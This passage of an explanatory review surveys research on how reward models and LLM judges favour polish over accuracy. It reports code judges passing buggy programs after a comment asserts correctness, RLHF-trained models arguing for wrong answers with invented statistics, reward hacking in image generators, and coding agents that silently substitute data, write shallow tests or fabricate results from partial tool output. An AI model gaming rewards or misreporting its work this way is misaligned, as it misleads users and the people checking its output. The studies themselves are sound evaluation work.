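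One of the incorrect programs calculates how many power strips a house needs. The house has a single socket, each strip has *a* sockets, and the owner wants *b* empty ones. This version has the same logic, with clearer variable names, and includes the added comment:

```python
# correct code
a, b = map(int, input().split())
missing = b - a
if missing < 0:
    print(0)
else:
    strips = 1
    while missing > 0:
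        missing -= a - 1
        strips += 1
    print(strips)
```

If each strip has 8 sockets and the owner wants 3, the answer is one strip, but the program prints 0. Without the comment, the judge identified this error and rejected the program. With the comment, the judge still wrote that the output should be 1, but passed the program anyway.

Comments like this make judges more lenient toward all programs, including correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B was so strict without the comment that it passed only 49% of the correct Python programs, but with the comment it passed 83%. It also passed many more incorrect programs, yet its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. This gain was accidental, because the comment carries no information about whether the code works.

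Random names also tended to make judges more lenient, whereas a preference for tidy code would make them stricter. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. A simpler possibility is that the names make the logic harder to follow. In the power strip example, the judge seems to have lost track of the mistake, since it called the wrong output correct once the names were random.

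Large amounts of padding had a similar effect. Adding one unused function did not shift verdicts in a consistent direction, but adding six raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate for incorrect Python programs from 36.5% to about 55%. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced some of these shifts but did not remove them.

### Judges that reject working code

Model judges can also be too strict. Jin and Chen reported that language models rejected a large share of correct programs, especially when asked to explain and fix the fault. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated their study with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and then checked whether the programs treated as correct were in fact correct.

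Many were not. The test code released with one of the benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed every function that loaded, including 252 from the buggy set. Farrag first removed programs whose labels conflicted with stronger tests. That left 424 programs labelled correct, and a further search for inputs that would break them found defects in 79. The share of "correct" programs that the models rejected fell at each step:

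| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after the further search | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include programs in Java. In 29 of 39 cases that Farrag confirmed late in the search, a model that rejected the program had already named the real defect, so much of the models' apparent strictness was accuracy. The final figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because Farrag searched mainly the programs they had rejected. If a program that every model accepted has a hidden defect, those acceptances still count as correct.

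If 10 programs in 100 have bugs, a typical model at the final rates would still wrongly reject about 3 of the 90 working programs when asked only for a verdict, and about 5 when asked to explain and fix. Following its advice on those programs could break them, since 29% of the proposed fixes to working code failed the tests or did not run. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs.

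Models also differ greatly in how often they reject correct hardware designs. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, another 2026 study, in which the rate ranged from 2% to 59% across 12 current models.

GPT-4o passed 36.9% of the incorrect Python programs in Moon and colleagues' experiment, compared with 1% in Farrag's study. Newer models are better at this work, but bugs planted in short functions may also be easier to find than contestants' own mistakes. Farrag did not add comments or rename variables, so the study does not show whether current judges still respond to such changes.

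### What developers value in code

Developers want more from code than correct output. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges and reward models with developers' choices between two pieces of code. The choices came from code completion, chat and requested edits, with about 500 from each.

They listed qualities on which the two options might differ, such as clarity or error handling, and had GPT-5.1 mark which option did better on each. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's, to estimate how much weight each quality carried.

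In code completion, model judges tended to give more weight than developers to whether the code fitted its intended function, and less to whether it was clear and explicit. GPT-5's weight on function was 0.57 higher than the developers', and its weight on clarity was 0.50 lower. The weights are on a logarithmic scale, so if a completion were better on function alone, the odds of GPT-5 choosing it would be about 1.8 times those implied by the developers' weight.

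If readable code counts as polish, these judges cared about polish less than people did. But their attention to function does not prove accuracy, because nobody ran the code to get the marks. In one example, a completion lost marks for function because it spelled out the first case separately, although this made it clearer and the developer preferred it.

In chat, the judges came closer to preferring polish. Several, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, gave more weight to explanations of the code than developers did, and others gave less weight than developers did to detail specific to the user's problem. In edits, two judges gave clarity less weight than developers did, and one gave it more.

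Many of the judges' choices were also unstable. Selene 1 Mini, a small model trained for judging, agreed with developers on 64% of the chat pairs where swapping the order of the answers did not change its choice, but on only 19% of all the pairs. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test that gave models pairs of working Python programs that differed in matters of taste, such as the number of comments. Qwen3-8B chose by position, and never stuck with the same option when the researchers reversed the order. Before the reversal it had seemed consistent, because in 90% of cases it chose the code that matched the description it had preferred.

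### Which preferences affect accuracy

The table sets out which of these preferences can lift a wrong answer above a right one, or persuade a judge to pass it.

| Preference | Is it a preference for polish? | Does it help wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct wording over hedging | Yes | Yes |
| Code that claims to be correct | Yes, for a confident tone | Yes |
| Length and formatting | Yes, though some newer reward models penalise length | Probably, on RM-Bench |
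| Flattery, jargon, vagueness | Yes | Not tested |
| Agreement with the user | No, it changes the answer itself | Yes, when the user is wrong |
| Random names, unused functions | No, they make code less tidy | Yes, in older judges |
| A model family's style | No, it is familiarity | Not tested |
| Rejecting working code | No, it is strictness | No, it penalises right answers |

Confidence is the only kind of polish that clearly helped wrong answers in both text and code. It also made Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlook errors. The evidence that tidiness helps incorrect code is much weaker. Judges passed more incorrect programs when the names were random than when they were meaningful, and none of these experiments tested the choice that the two sales scripts present, between neat code with a bug and messier code that works.

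## Experiments that train or steer models on preferences

An audit shows which of two finished outputs a reward model scores higher, but not what a generator will produce once a developer trains it to raise that score. The generator may learn to score well in ways that no auditor thought to test. In training experiments, researchers examine this directly by training the same generator on different rewards and comparing the outputs. If everything else stays the same, the reward caused any difference.

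Training on preferences can make outputs less accurate for three reasons. Raters may prefer the less accurate output, in which case a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still score it higher. The reward model may predict their choices poorly. Or training may optimize the generator so heavily that it produces outputs unlike any the raters compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

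### Faces that become more attractive

Mannering and colleagues trained two generators to raise their preference scores. They used HPSv2.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore for an older type of generator that makes only faces. Both training methods calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the score, then adjust the weights to increase it.

After each of three rounds of training, the researchers generated 5,000 faces and scored their attractiveness with a separate model trained on people's judgments of real photographs. Average attractiveness rose during training in both generators, and the faces became less varied. The second generator's faces also became younger and more often female, and it often produced a white face from the same random starting point that had earlier produced a non-white one.

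Both runs also removed visible defects, so part of the rise in score was a real improvement. Removing defects may account for some of the rise in attractiveness.

Steering changes an image generator's output without changing its weights. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and a method called ReNO adjusts that noise in small steps so that the picture scores higher. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1, a model that predicts human preferences, on 5,000 images per generator, all from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SDXL-Turbo, which had not followed the prompt well before steering, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

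On PixArt-α, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces stopped matching the prompt. It should have fallen, because HPSv2.1 scores how well a picture fits its prompt as well as how appealing it is. The rise was only weakly predictable from the audits, in which HPSv2.1 had done slightly better than chance on the unflattering prompts. But a steering method can change whichever features raise the score most, and here those features made faces attractive.

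In a longer run of 50 steps, the researchers prompted PixArt-α for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face, with 100 images per prompt. Nearly all the faces looked very attractive, whatever the prompt. According to an automatic classifier, 61 of the 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male.

The attractiveness model matches people's yes-or-no labels 81% of the time, and it may respond to smooth skin or make-up, so the exact figures are uncertain. The steering runs also used only HPSv2.1. Repeating them with CLIP, which had done well on unflattering prompts without being trained on preferences, would show more clearly whether preference data is the cause.

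### Unflattering prompts after preference training

Guo and colleagues compared existing generators before and after other developers had trained them, using the same 300 plain captions and unflattering rewrites as in their test of reward models. For each caption and its rewrite, they used HPSv3 to score the generator's two pictures against the plain caption. HPSv3 gives flawed pictures much lower scores, so a large drop from the plain caption's picture to the rewrite's suggests that the generator added the requested flaws.

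| Generator | What its further training rewarded | Drop in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point, probably already tuned for looks | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point | 5.2 |
| The same, trained on GenEval | Showing the requested objects | 4.9 |
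| The same, trained on PickScore | Users' preferences | 2.8 |

The last three rows give the best-controlled comparison, because both trained versions start from the same generator and use the same training algorithm. Training on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear, hardly changed the drop, while training on PickScore nearly halved it. The choice of reward, rather than further training itself, therefore made the pictures cleaner than requested.

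However, a cleaner picture can still count as a success. Guo and colleagues also had the language model Qwen judge whether the picture made from the unflattering prompt fitted that prompt better than the picture made from the plain one. DanceFlux failed this test about 64% of the time. The version trained on PickScore did not succeed significantly less often than the model it started from (p = 0.57). Even a slight advantage counted as success, so a generator could pass by adding faint flaws. The contrast with DanceFlux is also consistent with the audit, in which PickScore did much better than HPSv2.1 on unflattering prompts.

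DanceFlux's developers also included CLIP, a good measure of prompt match, in the reward, but it was evidently not enough to offset HPSv2.1, at least with the weights they chose.

DanceFlux also did badly with negative emotions. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts with a gap for an emotion, filled each gap with four emotions in turn, and used BLIP to score how well the resulting face showed the emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry, 0.33 for fearful and 0.36 for sad ones. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 on all four. When the prompt specified a negative emotion, DanceFlux usually produced a neutral or even cheerful face.

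Flux Krea is the exception among the generators trained on preferences. It added flaws more readily than any other Flux model and scored 0.65 for anger, although its 0.45 for fear was slightly below Flux Dev's. Its developers trained it to match their own taste and started from a rawer version of Flux. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a generator ignore unflattering requests, but the comparison can't show whether the developers' taste or the starting point explains Flux Krea's results.

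### Garish colours and extra limbs

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* by training the generator Janus-Pro on one set of prompts with four different rewards. The rewards were the Human Preference Score (HPS); Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

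The HPS reward produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while scores for showing the right objects fell. The run began to collapse after about 1,200 of roughly 3,000 planned steps. The detector and ORM rewards produced plain scenes built around a central object, with lower scores for visual appeal. All four rewards led to structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

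Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier and moderately raised both scores. But the colours stayed too strong and the structural errors remained, because neither reward reliably detects them. Hong and colleagues tested this on 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as defective. HPS scored the other picture higher in 53% of pairs, and the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202.

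The researchers then added a reward for avoiding such errors, which they call ArtifactReward. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic defects, and converts the probabilities of the two possible answers into a score:

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question given to Qwen, without retraining the model. It tried the question on about 200 labelled pictures, used the mistakes to suggest new wordings and kept those that worked best. One resulting version is an instruction to look for faults in lighting, placement and blending but to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward scored 80% on the 202 pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing models.

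Adding it to training made pictures more realistic. The table shows scores on the WISE benchmark for the larger version of Janus-Pro, which has 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o assigns the scores, and higher is better.

| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
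| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made these pictures better looking but less realistic. Using ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but removed most of the gain in looks. On the smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, HPS alone improved all three scores, and realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452. That generator was poor enough for all three to improve together, which Blau and Michaeli's theory allows for a system far from the limit.

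GPT-4o supplied these scores, so they would not reflect any defect that GPT-4o fails to detect. ArtifactReward also measures only whether a picture is plausible, which would be no basis for lowering the score of an attractive, well-formed face when someone had asked for a plain one.

### When people approve more wrong answers

The best-known experiment on text and code is two years old and used small models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three things that developers often treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and the reward used in training.

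In one task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model fitted to people's ratings of such arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The other task was to write short programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem.

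The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Participants earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how approval changed, and how often people accepted wrong answers to problems that the model failed both before and after training.

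| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes.

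After training, the Llama model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. This is a form of polish.

The incorrect programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. The later model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. Like the sales script, it failed silently, but its code was messy, so people were misled by the successful run rather than by tidy code.

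Wen and colleagues also trained both models on correctness, using the known answers and the full set of tests. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. On the reading task, the model's arguments were often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and readers tended to say they were unsure.

### The dispute over the reading task

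In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and found that the training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument.

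A model in that position can only guess and argue well, because it has no way to learn to be right. A reward model that cannot check the argument will reward it for sounding good. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. This is an extreme case of a rater seeing only part of what happened.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also gave both models much more of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. A reward model fitted to ordinary chat preferences therefore made answers more accurate once it could compare them with the source.

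They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their check does not fully support this. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The full story was necessary for the large gain in accuracy, but another of their changes stopped the decline.

Wen's team said they had deliberately limited the information available, because real supervisors cannot check every long text. That is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, but a weaker reason to withhold it from the model answering the question, because no supervisor could have trained that model to answer accurately without the story.

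Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models stands. However, it is now in doubt whether ordinary preference training on reading tasks would produce such models. The doubts about programming are milder. The set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has rerun that task without these limits.

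### Preference, reward-model error or too much training

The programming task is the best evidence that raters' own judgment can cause the harm. The two-test reward matched evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as evaluators matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. Its main fault was that it copied a weak way of checking code. The run trained on correctness supports this, since it used the same type of training with a different reward and greatly reduced the harm.

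The extra limbs in the images from Hong and colleagues' study point to reward-model error instead. People noticed and marked the defects, but HPS could barely distinguish the defective images from those without defects.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested reward-model error more directly. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four reward models, two weak at predicting human choices (CLIP at 60% and HPS at 73%) and two strong (ICT and HP, both at about 88%). They then measured the share of pictures that scored higher than the original generator's on all four. That share was 7.4% with one version of their method, and rose to 14.9% when a monitoring model could drop weak reward models at the first signs of reward hacking.

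Ba and colleagues also blame the usual training formula, which sets one target score for every prompt although some prompts can earn higher scores than others:

loss = C − weighted sum of rewards

C is a constant, so it doesn't affect the direction of training. The formula pushes every score upwards, with no measure of when a picture is as good as its prompt allows. The researchers estimated a separate ceiling for each prompt by generating 50 pictures and finding the best combinations of scores. With these ceilings alone, 29.8% of pictures improved on both strong rewards, little different from the 26% to 30% for various mixtures under the usual formula. The full method, which also matches pictures to the best combinations and drops weak rewards, reached 48.0%.

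Ten people preferred the full method's pictures to the original generator's 76% of the time, and to those from training on HPS alone 74% of the time. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 93, so each may rest on fewer comparisons than you would expect from the study's 300 prompts. The raters judged both visual appeal and fidelity to the prompt, so their votes don't show which of the two improved.

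Fidelity to the prompt may not have improved. The method dropped two of the four rewards as "weak", meaning poor at predicting preferences, and one of these was CLIP, the only one designed purely to match pictures with prompts. The full method's pictures beat the original's on CLIP only 44% of the time, although their average CLIP score rose slightly. A reward model that predicts people's preferences more accurately should lead to pictures with fewer extra limbs, but it will also reproduce any taste for polish more accurately.

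Training too hard is difficult to separate from the other two causes because it magnifies them. In the invented bridge example, training with β = 0.1 turned raters' 59% preference for the polished false answer into a 98% chance that the model would give it. With the same preference and β = 1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, that chance would be only 59%. A direct test would hold the reward fixed, vary β, and have people check the outputs for accuracy at each setting.

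It is still unclear why PixArt-α, after steering, made attractive faces when asked for unattractive ones. Raters favour attractive faces, and the guide for HPSv2's raters put appeal ahead of the prompt, so HPSv2.1 may have learned their preferences correctly. But no one has shown people the request alongside the faces from before and after steering. If people chose the later face, the reward model would be reproducing their preference; if they chose the earlier one, the fault would lie in the reward model or in how far the steering went.

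## What image generators and coding agents do in use

Reports from systems in use can show what reaches users, but they seldom isolate a cause because companies often change a product's data, model and training method together. The fullest account for images comes from Krea, a company that sells image-generation tools. It describes the "AI look", the waxy skin, soft texture, blurred background and strong colour common in generated pictures. The evidence for code comes from one developer's small test and three larger studies, mostly of agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and use other tools.

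### Krea's explanation of the AI look

In July 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs, the developer of the Flux generators, released Flux Krea, which added requested flaws more readily than the other Flux models in Guo and colleagues' tests. Black Forest Labs, in *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, called the model "opinionated" and said it overcame the oversaturated AI look. Krea explained its reasoning in a technical post, which LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details* retells closely. Krea sells access to its generators and Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences, so both had an interest in making rival pictures sound bland.

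Krea argues that developers concentrated on benchmarks that check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, such as a horse riding an astronaut, and neglected the messy, varied look of early generators. That neglect may explain why the AI look lasted, but training for the right objects does not seem to produce that look. In Guo and colleagues' tests, training on GenEval, a benchmark of this kind, hardly weakened a generator's response to requests for flaws.

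Krea also blames the scoring models that developers use to select training pictures. It found that the LAION aesthetic predictor gave higher scores to pictures that were bright, showed women, or had blurred backgrounds or overly soft textures. Taylor and colleagues' audit supports the finding about women. Krea adds that many scorers are versions of CLIP and shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A face that fills a third of the picture's width is then about 75 pixels across, which is probably too small to show pores, so these scorers may be unable to reward natural skin. Scorers differ, though, and PickScore reportedly gives higher scores to dim lighting and muted colours, the opposite of what Krea complains about.

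### Why pooled tastes might produce smooth skin

Krea's main argument is that mixing people's aesthetic tastes is "almost adversarial". If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawing, a model trained on both sets of choices will satisfy neither. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's post, says such compromises result in simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and a collapse in the range of colour. Krea accepts that pooling many people's judgments helps where there is a right answer, as with lettering, anatomy or match with the prompt.

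An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of all raters like a harsh camera flash and give it +1, while the other half give it −1. Everyone slightly likes smooth skin and gives it +0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two groups cancel out, so pictures with flash win half their comparisons and a reward model learns a score of 0 for flash. Pictures with smooth skin win 55% of theirs, so the model learns a score of 0.2 for smooth skin.

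If a generator starts out smoothing half its faces and a developer trains it with β = 0.1, the odds of smooth skin rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), so the trained generator smooths about 88% of faces. The raters' weak but shared taste for smooth skin causes this increase. Their strong tastes about flash cancel out, so the generator uses flash as often as before.

The example also shows a gap in Krea's argument. Training only on the raters who like flash would put a harsh flash in nearly every picture, but it would still smooth 88% of the faces, because those raters like smooth skin too. Training on a narrow taste removes the AI look only if the people with that taste dislike the look. Krea's team disliked it, so the team may have succeeded more because of what its members liked than because so few people were choosing.

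### How Krea built its generator

Krea started from flux-dev-raw, a version of Flux that Black Forest Labs had not yet tuned for looks. Most openly available generators have already had that tuning, and Krea considered their style too hard to change. Krea also argues that early training should include ugly pictures, provided their captions describe the flaws accurately. A generator that has never learned what blur looks like cannot avoid blur when a user asks it to.

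Krea then fine-tuned the model on pictures its staff had picked by hand and on good outputs from its earlier generator, Krea 1. After that, it trained the model, often in several rounds, on the preferences of raters who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses. Krea says that good results need fewer than a million examples, and that training on existing public preference datasets had led to unexpected behaviour.

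Krea did not report a matching model trained on pooled preferences, so its account, like Guo and colleagues' comparison, cannot separate the effect of the narrow taste from that of the raw starting point. The hand-picked pictures may also have mattered. In a public discussion of the release, Krea's lead researcher said that a reward much like Blau and Michaeli's discriminator had not worked well, and that fine-tuning directly on good photographs was the most reliable method.

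Black Forest Labs also reports that Flux Krea beat earlier open generators in human preference tests and matched one of its own commercial models. It does not describe the raters. If they were ordinary people with mixed tastes, the result is hard to reconcile with Krea's theory, because a reward model trained on their choices should have favoured pictures like Flux Krea's. One possible explanation is that raters in the older public datasets rarely had such pictures to choose from.

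### Krea's second generator

When Krea (2026) announced a new generator, Krea 2, in May 2026, it repeated its complaint that most image models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe how the company built the generator from scratch. They used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, because these scores can wrongly rate deliberate blur as low quality. They also kept AI-generated pictures out of the first stage of training because they had found that even a small share of them biased the results.

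Their account suggests that raters are not the only cause of the AI look. Before any preference training, early versions of Krea 2 often produced images with too much saturation and problems with texture. Fine-tuning on a small set of pictures chosen to the developer's taste helped correct both.

Other details match the training experiments. When Lee and colleagues rewarded an image generator only for visual appeal and for matching the prompt, it could learn to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose models used as judges often missed these faults. The team trained a separate reward model to detect them. Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward has the same aim.

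The team also trained a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed ones. Prompt expanders can end up using a single safe style that scores well, so the team added a reward for variety among the pictures made from each prompt. When they reduced the reward's weight too far, the pictures quickly became more alike.

According to Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large*, the large version of Krea 2 had "softer post-training" than the medium one and produces rawer, more textured pictures. It is particularly good at motion blur and grain. This fits the idea that heavy preference training smooths pictures, but the large version is also more than twice the size of the medium one, which could explain some of the difference.

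### Pictures that look like phone photographs

Some large companies' generators have also moved away from the AI look. Johnson (2025) tried Google's Nano Banana Pro in *Google's AI model is getting really good at spoofing phone photos* and concluded that its pictures seemed real because they resembled phone snapshots, with a bright, flat exposure, slightly crunchy detail and most of the scene in focus. Ben Sandofsky, co-founder of the camera app Halide, noticed the aggressive sharpening typical of phones and the kind of noise a tiny sensor produces. Most generated photographs, he said, "feel far too clean". TWiT's *How AI Image Generators Are Becoming Better Through Imperfections* names Adobe Firefly as another generator that copies such flaws.

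Preferences may be changing along with the pictures. Once people recognise waxy skin and perfect light as signs of AI, they may prefer pictures with clutter and noise, and would then vote against the polish they used to favour. This explanation is plausible, but Johnson was describing pictures, not Google's training. Google could have produced the same effect without consulting raters, by training on more phone photographs.

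Giving a generated picture the noise and sharpening of a phone photo does not make it more faithful to the world, because those features come from the camera rather than the scene. It may make generated pictures as a group more natural, since many real photographs come from phones, but it also makes each one easier to mistake for a record of a real event.

Not everyone sees the change. Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers and entered the fake premium era* compares newer generators from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Its reviewer found them mostly competent, but complained that they make reality look like a product render. TechRadar's *Now almost every image looks flat or cartoonish* follows up complaints on Reddit about Google's Nano Banana 2. The reporter preferred ChatGPT's pictures, but thought this was because ChatGPT had improved rather than because Google's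 generator had got worse. These are individual impressions of a few pictures, so they cannot show how image generators in general are changing.

### A column that does not exist

Jamie Twiss argued in *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that coding assistants used to fail with obvious errors but now more often produce code that runs and is subtly wrong. To test this, Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a short Python program and the error message it produced, and asked for a fix. The program failed because it used a column missing from its data table, and no change to the code could supply the missing data.

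The first line below is the faulty one. The second is the kind of repair that GPT-5 made:

```python
df['new_column'] = df['index_value'] + 1   # fails: no such column
df['new_column'] = df.index + 1            # runs, using row numbers
```

The repaired program fills the new column with row numbers plus one, which are unrelated to the missing data. Twiss ran the request ten times on each model, and GPT-5 made this substitution every time. GPT-4 explained in three runs that the column was probably missing, added a check or an error message in six, and repeated the faulty line in one. GPT-4.1 printed the existing columns in nine runs so that the user could look for the problem.

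This is a clear silent failure, but the test has two weaknesses. First, Twiss had asked for finished code without commentary, which discouraged the most useful reply, an explanation of the problem. GPT-4 ignored that instruction three times to give one, so a model that follows instructions more closely could do worse here, though it could still write code that reports the problem, as GPT-4 usually did. Second, someone who writes "index_value" might well mean the row index, so GPT-5's guess was less arbitrary than it would have been for a missing column called "price".

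Twiss suspects that companies train their models on whether users accept the suggested code. Inexperienced users may accept anything that runs, which would teach a model to avoid visible errors above all else. This would be the sales script's problem on a large scale. However, Twiss is guessing about private training methods, and the test provides no evidence for the guess.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so its results are a poor guide to current models. Finding out how current models behave would require giving them the same request, preferably with several column names and with permission to explain.

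### Tests that use stand-ins

Coding agents also write tests, and a test can be a silent failure if it passes without checking anything important. Programmers often replace a slow or hard-to-reach component, such as a database, with a stand-in called a mock. The test then shows only that the program works with the mock. A test of the sales script, for example, might replace the file reader with a mock that always supplies clean rows. That test would pass whether the script reported the damaged row or skipped it.

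In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined about 1.25 million changes, or commits, that programmers and agents made to 2,168 software projects in 2025. They identified agents' commits by the recorded author and co-author names. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, against 13% for other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, against 26% of other commits.

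Part of this gap comes from which projects agents work on. Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same project. In 179 projects with many agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a difference they class as small. In 282 projects with fewer agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference they class as negligible.

The study also doesn't assess whether each mock was needed. It counts any commit that added at least one mock, so agents would score higher just by making larger commits. Some of the other commits may contain unlabelled AI-written code, which would hide part of any real difference. Hora and Robbes suggest that agents may favour mocks because tests that use them are easier to generate.

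### Tests that pass but check too little

Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, looked at the quality of mocks instead of their number. One of their examples is a program that charges a bank card and tries again if the bank's system times out. The correct version stops once the bank approves the payment, but a faulty version sends another request. Both report success, so a test that checks only the final answer passes both. A test that also checks that the program contacted the bank exactly twice catches the fault.

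The researchers took 165 sets of tests for Java and Python programs, removed everything to do with mocks, and asked models to write the missing parts. Six language models worked alone, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three coding agents, all running DeepSeek-v4-pro, could also explore the project and run the tests.

The agents' finished tests almost always passed, partly because the set-up saved an agent's work only once every test had passed. The researchers then compared the new parts with reference versions. A model scores 100 if it writes every reference item and nothing else. The table gives the average scores.

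| Part of the test | Models alone, Java | Agents, Java | Models alone, Python | Agents, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which components to replace | 78 | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| How the stand-ins respond | 62 | 69 | 68 | 49 |
| Checks on how the program uses them | 62 | 62 | 72 | 45 |

Being able to run tests helped agents write tests that passed, but did not reliably make those tests more faithful to the reference. In Python, DeepSeek scored 64 on the stand-ins' responses when it worked alone, well above the agents' average of 49. Giving agents more time raised the share of tests that ran, within limits, but did not make the tests more faithful.

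Two different stand-in responses can test a program equally well, so a mismatch is not always a mistake. Ning and colleagues therefore also planted faults in the way programs used other components and counted how many the new tests caught. The agents' tests passed more often than those of models working alone, but they did not consistently catch more of the planted faults.

### Agents that accept half a file

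The sales script dropped a damaged row without reporting it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied almost the same situation by making agents' tools fail on purpose. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs, and compared each final answer with the true one. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

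The researchers call it fabrication when an agent states a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Agents did this in 17.3% of runs across all the faults, and in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned partial data. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted that they had no result in 78.1%.

The fabrication rate for partial data may understate the danger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. In some of these, for example, the tool had only one row to return. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate among them was about 56%.

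To check that the content of the reply was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

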